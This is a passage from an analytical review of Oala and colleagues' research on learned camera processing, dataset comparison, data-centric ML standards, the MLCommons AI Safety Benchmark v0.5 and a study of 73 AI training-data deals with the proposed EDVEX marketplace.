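The third method, *drift optimization*, uses the same calculation to help the model. Training adjusts the camera's processing and the task model together so that the pictures suit the task. Oala and colleagues call this the *learned* version, and the one that keeps the processing at its standard settings the *frozen* version. They tried both on pictures of normal brightness and on artificially dimmed ones, and they also trained models on raw data that had only been demosaiced.

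| Training method | Cells (average accuracy) | Drones (average IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, dimmed pictures | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Frozen, dimmed pictures | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Learned, normal brightness | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Frozen, normal brightness | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Raw data | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The scores of 0.75 and 0.54 on dimmed cell pictures are averages over the course of training, so a model that learns slowly gets a low score even if it ends up nearly as good. In the first experiment, models with fixed processing reached 0.82 on cells after full training, well above the frozen average of 0.67 here. The table therefore mainly shows that the cell model learned faster and more steadily when it could adjust the processing. Adjusting the processing gave no benefit on the dimmed drone pictures, and on the cells, raw data alone did about as well as learned processing.

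The learned processing sometimes left visible flaws in the pictures, which may have helped the model by adding variety to its training examples. But these flaws would be a problem in a hospital where staff look at the same pictures. Oala and colleagues expect a trade-off between what looks good to people and what works for the model. A lab could avoid it by keeping the raw data and making two pictures from it, one for people and one for the model.

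Other researchers have since developed learned processing much further. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) built *RAW-Adapter*, which adjusts the camera's processing and also passes information from it into the task model. They report better results than earlier methods on object detection and on labelling parts of a scene, and they tested it on 17 kinds of disturbance to raw images. They also explain that training on raw data alone is difficult because raw datasets are small. The two they discuss have 4,259 and 2,230 images, while ImageNet, a standard collection of ordinary pictures, has over a million. Models that aren't first trained on such large collections can do much worse.

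Learned processing also depends on the sensor, which Oala's framework leaves out. In *UniISP* (2026), a system trained on raw images from a Nikon camera scored 38.4 (higher is better) at finding people, bicycles and cars in that camera's pictures. The same system trained on a Sony camera scored 32.1 on the Nikon pictures, below the 34.2 of a detector that used the raw data directly. A hospital that tuned its processing to one microscope could lose the benefit when it bought another.

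Training a more robust model may not require exact raw data, though. *RawVLA* (2026), a system for controlling robots that adapts its camera processing to the scene, performed better in bad lighting in both simulation and real tasks. Its simulated raw data came from running the processing backwards on ordinary pictures, and the basic version left out the color mosaic and sensor noise. Oala and colleagues had rejected this shortcut because processing destroys information that nobody can fully recover. They are right, and the loss matters for a test meant to reproduce a particular camera.

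### What the method needs, and who benefits

The published method covers only the software that processes the sensor's output. Oala and colleagues say it can't yet simulate changes in lenses, color filters or the sensor itself, so it covers less than the "hardware-drift" described in the 2021 announcement. It also can't simulate a different stain or a new group of patients.

Raw data is also hard to get. Many cameras can supply it, but most labs and hospitals work with processed pictures. Testers also have to know how the camera they want to imitate processes its data. Cui and colleagues describe commercial processing software as opaque, so a tester would have to guess without the manufacturer's help.

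Oala and three of his co-authors worked at Dotphoton, which has a commercial interest in raw data. Dotphoton and Hamamatsu Photonics (2022) describe Dotphoton as a "raw image compression company" in their partnership announcement, and it would have more potential customers if more labs kept raw images. Raw files are large, and Dotphoton's Jetraw product makes them five to ten times smaller without losing information, according to the company's profile at Applied ML Days. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists the same range among the results of a project with the company.

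The company also paid for the collection of the drone images, and the team used Jetraw software to extract the raw microscope images and create the dimmed ones. The paper discloses this, and the team publicly released the code and data. They also reported results that don't help the company, such as no gain on dimmed drone images. The conflict of interest matters most for their broader advice that researchers should make raw data more widely available, since their experiments show benefits on two small datasets and provide little evidence about the cost of storage.

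Oala's homepage described his job at Dotphoton as "building towards metrological.ml". Metrology is the science of measurement, and the term fits the drift study, which treats an image as a physical measurement with known errors.

### Comparing datasets without raw data

A developer who has only finished pictures can still measure how much two datasets differ. Oala worked on this before the camera study, in *MixMOOD* (Calderon-Ramirez, Oala and colleagues, 2020). The paper concerns *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. This is attractive in medicine because experts' labels are expensive, but the unlabelled pictures may come from a different source from the labelled ones or show different things. The team tested the semi-supervised method MixMatch in 90 scenarios of mismatch across three image classification tasks.

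They found that choosing unlabelled pictures because they seemed to show similar things was unreliable. Comparing the numerical features that a general-purpose neural network extracted from both datasets worked better. The difference between these features correlated strongly with MixMatch's later accuracy, so developers could rank possible datasets before training. In a 2021 follow-up, Oala and Saul Calderon-Ramirez reported that matching datasets by their apparent content could make the results worse.

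This approach needs no knowledge of the camera, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the microscope, the stain or the patients. Oala's interval neural networks can help at a later stage by flagging doubtful parts of a reconstructed image, even when nobody knows the cause.

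## Shared datasets, a safety benchmark and data deals

The camera experiments needed raw images that few labs keep, and missing metadata had limited the medical audits. A tester can't do much about either problem, because other people usually collected the data long before the test. Since 2023 Oala has worked with larger groups that try to change how people make, describe and sell data.

### The case for data work

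Oala and colleagues wrote the DMLR report after a workshop on data-centric machine learning in Honolulu in July 2023. They describe researchers as alternating between designing algorithms and studying the data to learn how to improve them. They suspect that the field rewards work on algorithms too much and work on data too little.

Oala and colleagues' main example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the early 1990s, Wilson, Garris and Wilkinson at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology handed out handwriting forms and digitized the results, which others later turned into MNIST. By October 2023, the three researchers' original publications had fewer than 150 citations combined. The paper usually cited for MNIST, which introduced a neural network called LeNet, had 60,000 and didn't cite the earlier work. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the injustice, since many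 people cite the LeNet paper for the network rather than the dataset. Oala and colleagues also admit that some datasets, such as ImageNet, brought their makers plenty of recognition, and that the NeurIPS conference has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021.

They are also concerned about secrecy. In the 2010s, new algorithms typically relied on open datasets, but companies such as OpenAI now keep their training data private because it is so valuable. If outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, they can't rule out that its training data included the test questions.

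In the report, Oala and colleagues ask researchers to build and maintain public datasets together, with clear licenses and common technical standards. They want "living datasets" that contributors keep correcting and extending, as programmers do with open-source software. For ownership, they suggest *data trusts*, which are legal arrangements for managing access to data on agreed terms, and they point to experiments with traffic data in Delhi and health data in Switzerland. Their examples of community data work include a study by Oala and seven others on identifying crop diseases in Ghana.

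If a living dataset's contents change, however, benchmark scores from March and September may not be comparable, so every result needs a version number. The report invites readers to join a movement and contains no experiments. It doesn't estimate what the maintenance would cost. Its authors run several of the projects it recommends, and it appeared in the journal that it encourages readers to write for.

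Croissant, the most concrete of these projects, is a standard format for metadata. A Croissant file contains machine-readable information about a dataset, including its files, the meaning of its fields and its license. Different programs can then load the dataset without new code for each one. The format also helps auditors, because it gives dataset makers a standard place to record facts they might otherwise leave out. But it can't recover facts that nobody recorded, such as the ages of the leukaemia patients in the 2020 audits.

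Oala is one of 19 authors on the version of the Croissant paper that the DMLR report cites. The list is alphabetical, so his position in it doesn't reflect how much he contributed. His account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, includes a tool called "croissant-checker", which suggests he has also done practical work on the format.

### The MLCommons safety benchmark

MLCommons, which hosts Croissant, started a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023. Its first benchmark, version 0.5, came out in 2024 and tests chatbots for dangerous answers. Oala is one of nearly a hundred authors, who are again listed mostly alphabetically. The DMLR report cites the benchmark in a passage on why datasets need good metrics.

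In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) limit the benchmark to a single use case, an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. They point out that an assistant that suggests remedies in a doctor's office needs very different standards from one that helps novelists, so they don't try to measure whether a model is safe in general.

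They also defined three *personas*, or types of user: a typical adult, an adult who wants to do harm, and an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm. The last two ask simple questions and don't know how to get around a model's safety training. The team then drew up 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It left specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation, and sexual content for later.

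The team made the benchmark's 43,090 prompts by combining sentence fragments in templates. Many are therefore variations on the same request, and the test covers a much narrower range than 43,090 separately written prompts would. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, judged the answers. The share it judged unsafe determined a grade on a five-step scale from high to low risk, mostly by comparison with the safest of the smaller openly available models. Any systematic mistake by Llama Guard therefore directly affects the grade.

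Vidgen and colleagues say that nobody should use version 0.5 to assess the safety of a real system. They tested more than a dozen models but withheld the names. They also didn't measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, because they lacked the resources. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore get a perfect score.

The rules for publishing results are stricter than in most benchmarks. Developers may not train on the test prompts and must state which version of the test they used. They can't change the model or its safety features after advertising a result, and must present any altered system as untested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for violations.

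These rules and the narrow use case resemble the medical audits, where auditors also judged each tool against its intended use. This connection is an inference from the two methods.

In December 2024 MLCommons replaced version 0.5 with AILuminate v1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including specialized medical advice. MLCommons keeps the prompts for its official tests secret. Vidgen and colleagues had already considered this, because published prompts can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to them, but they recognized that people may not trust a test they can't inspect. Secret prompts are probably the better choice for a benchmark that companies will want to use in advertising, but outsiders then have to rely on MLCommons for the kind of scrutiny that revealed the odd robustness scores in the 2020 audits.

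### Seventy-three data deals

Companies that want more training data increasingly buy it. In the data deals paper, Jia and colleagues ask who gets the money. They distinguish *data generators*, who write posts or take pictures, from *aggregators*, such as Reddit or a publisher, which collect this material and sell it to AI companies.

They call their thesis the "economic data processing inequality", after a theorem in information theory. If Y is computed from X, and Z is computed only from Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does:

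I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Jia and colleagues argue that, similarly, the data generators' share of the value shrinks at each step from raw data to a trained model to the model's output. Unlike the theorem, which has a proof, their economic claim generalizes from examples and depends on how good they are.

The examples are 73 deals from 2016 to 2025 that Jia and colleagues found in public sources. News is the largest category with 26, and OpenAI is the most frequent buyer with 24. The amount is unknown for 57 of the deals. Of the other 16, one has a price per book and the rest add up to $677.3 million. Only six deals share revenue with the generators.

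Jia and colleagues conclude that the generators' royalties "round to almost zero". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a public amount, $2,500, and their table lists it as a price per book, from the publisher HarperCollins. It makes little sense to compare the price of one book with the total for 15 large deals. Nobody outside the other five deals knows what the generators received, so those amounts can't be assumed to be zero.

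The $677.3 million total includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million agreement with OpenAI, which makes up more than a third of it, but only one year of Google's $60 million annual payments to Reddit. So it is neither an annual figure nor the full value of the contracts. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than agreements, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI.

The news deals also fit the thesis less well than Reddit's do. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licenses by early 2024, according to Jia and colleagues, and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Newspapers have usually already paid their journalists, though the journalists may still deserve a share of the new income.

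Even with these corrections, the basic pattern is believable. Buyers negotiate with the owners of large collections, most terms are secret, and few known contracts mention the people who made the data. Jia and colleagues admit that their list leaves out many private deals and leans towards large American and English-language ones. They also say confidentiality kept them from disclosing some terms they knew.

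### Why the generators get so little

Jia and colleagues blame three faults in the market. One is lost provenance. When people copy a dataset, the record of who made it and on what terms often disappears. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked license information, and over half of the licenses listed contained errors. An AI company can't pay people if it doesn't know who they are. In medicine, provenance also matters for consent. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that patients of the Royal Free hospital in London hadn't been properly told how DeepMind would use their records.

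Data generators also have little bargaining power. A platform's users accept its terms with a click, which often let the platform reuse whatever they post. Jia and colleagues add that this can hurt AI companies too, because they have to buy from a few powerful platforms instead of an open market.

The third fault is poor pricing. Many buyers pay a fixed sum, and the known contracts don't appear to give generators more if the data turns out to be very useful. Without a stake in the outcome, generators have no financial reason to correct errors or keep consent records up to date. The data deals therefore affect the quality of models and tests, which would explain some of the gaps that auditors find.

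The authors say these faults reinforce each other. People who can't prove that the data is theirs bargain badly, get a one-off payment at best, and then have no reason to keep track of its provenance.

Jia and colleagues go further, calling the current system unsustainable because they expect data generators who get nothing in return to eventually supply less and worse data. They offer no measurements of such a decline. People wrote on Reddit for years without expecting money, so a lack of royalties alone may not stop them. The prediction is more plausible for data that is expensive to make, such as expert labels on medical images.

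### The proposed exchange

Their solution is the Equitable Data-Value Exchange (EDVEX), a design for a marketplace with three layers. They have not built any of it or run a pilot.

The matching layer would help a developer find data for a particular task. The exchange would take a small sample from each dataset, train small models on the samples and use the results to predict how much each full dataset would improve a large model. It would then recommend the best combination, and the owners of those datasets would form a temporary "data union" to sell them together.

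The provenance layer would attach a record to every dataset and model, showing which sources went into it and how. Existing tools require people to enter much of this by hand, so Jia and colleagues want common machine learning software to log it automatically. They don't yet know how to store the records efficiently for millions of contributors, or how much developers would agree to reveal about their methods.

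The pricing layer would set a price for the whole bundle, for example through bids or according to the predicted improvement, and then divide the money. For the division Jia and colleagues suggest the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory. Imagine adding the datasets one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each dataset adds to the bundle's value when its turn comes. A dataset's share is the average of these amounts:

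share of dataset i = average over all orders of [value with i − value just before i]

Suppose a buyer pays $12,000 for three sets of cell images. Two labs offer interchangeable sets from camera A, and a third lab offers a set from camera B. A set from either camera is worth $6,000 to the buyer, but a second set from camera A adds nothing. The camera-B lab adds $6,000 regardless of the order in which the sets are added, so it gets $6,000. Each camera-A lab adds $6,000 if its set is added before the other lab's and nothing if it is added after, so each gets the average, $3,000.

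This seems fair, but working it out exactly means training a model on every combination of datasets. Three datasets have eight combinations, including the empty one, while 30 have more than a billion. Faster approximations exist, some of them by Jia and her co-author Jiachen Wang. The paper's open problems include whether predictions from small models hold for other types of data and more complex tasks.

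A more basic difficulty is that the exchange would price data by its effect on a test score, which depends on the choice of test data. In the earlier two-camera example, suppose new training images would raise accuracy on camera B from 70% to 98%. The overall score would rise by 2.8 percentage points on the developer's test set, where only one image in ten comes from camera B. For a clinic that owns only camera B, it would rise by 28 points, making the same images look ten times as valuable. Jia and colleagues recognize parts of this problem and ask how to reward data that makes a model fairer or more robust, and how to stop sellers from tailoring their data to the test. Without good answers, the exchange would pay least for the unusual data that a narrow test set misses.

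### Falling prices and synthetic data

If thousands of people can supply similar data, buyers can choose the cheapest. Jia and colleagues reply that a dataset that looks redundant may be valuable when combined with others, for example because it contains more cases from a minority group. Data unions could also set minimum terms so that their members don't undercut each other. But Jia and colleagues concede that prices may still fall for truly interchangeable data, and they leave this for future research.

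The Shapley value doesn't solve the problem either. If 100 labs offered the same camera-A images in the example, each would get $60, and only if the buyer dealt with all of them, even though it needs just one. EDVEX could help owners of rare data, such as a clinic with an unusual microscope, but it probably wouldn't bring ordinary internet users much income.

Another objection is that AI companies may stop needing human data because models can generate *synthetic data* for training. Jia and colleagues answer that models trained repeatedly on synthetic data can degrade, a problem called *model collapse*. They add that good synthetic data is expensive to make and often starts from real examples, and they expect robotics, self-driving cars and healthcare to keep needing real measurements.

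The argument from healthcare is convincing because a model can't learn how a new microscope or stain will change an image without recorded examples. Model collapse is a weaker argument for paying data generators. Other research that the paper cites found that developers can avoid it by keeping the original human data alongside the synthetic data, so they may not have to buy much more.

Buyers still want real data. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article, AI labs now buy the code and internal messages of failed startups. One broker has handled more than 150 such deals. In August 2026 Google paid $10 million for data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, or less than two cents per message. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. The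 airline sold messages that its employees had written, much as in the deals that Jia and colleagues criticize. According to the article, no company has published a test of whether such data works better than the alternatives, so nobody outside the labs can tell whether the price was reasonable.

Some companies now offer to pay individuals. Verb opened a marketplace in August 2026 where consumers can sell their personal data directly to companies, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). SignSplit launched in October with $400 million and a promise to help people get paid for their contributions to AI, according to Wheatley's *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (2026). The launches show that investors and founders see a business in direct payment, but it isn't yet clear that the payments will be worth having.

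### Brickroad's interest

Oala's employer, Brickroad, is also in this business. *Alternative or Emo Data?*, an issue of the data-industry newsletter It's Pronounced Data, describes the company as automating how AI labs find, evaluate and buy data. Its writer calls the people at Brickroad "good friends" and reports that they were raising $2 million from investors. Brickroad's advertisement in *Raising Cannes*, from the same newsletter, offers software agents that search for companies with useful data and send subscribers a steady supply of contacts.

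In the data deals paper, Jia and colleagues recommend services very similar to Brickroad's. They write that EDVEX would create market opportunities for companies that build search tools and pricing systems. Brickroad hosts the interactive version of their table of deals, and they thank Freeman Lewin, the contact for Brickroad's investors, for help with checking the list. The paper's first page gives Oala's affiliation with Brickroad. The conflict of interest doesn't affect the count of 73 deals, which anyone can check against the public sources. It matters more for their claim that the market needs new infrastructure rather than alternatives such as stricter laws or stronger unions, which they dismiss rather quickly.

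Brickroad's advertised product also serves the buyers. The company promises to find data suppliers before they appear in any catalog. This could bring a small company its first customer, which is the purpose of EDVEX's matching layer. But a company that has never sold data probably doesn't know what its data is worth, and it would be negotiating with a buyer who does.
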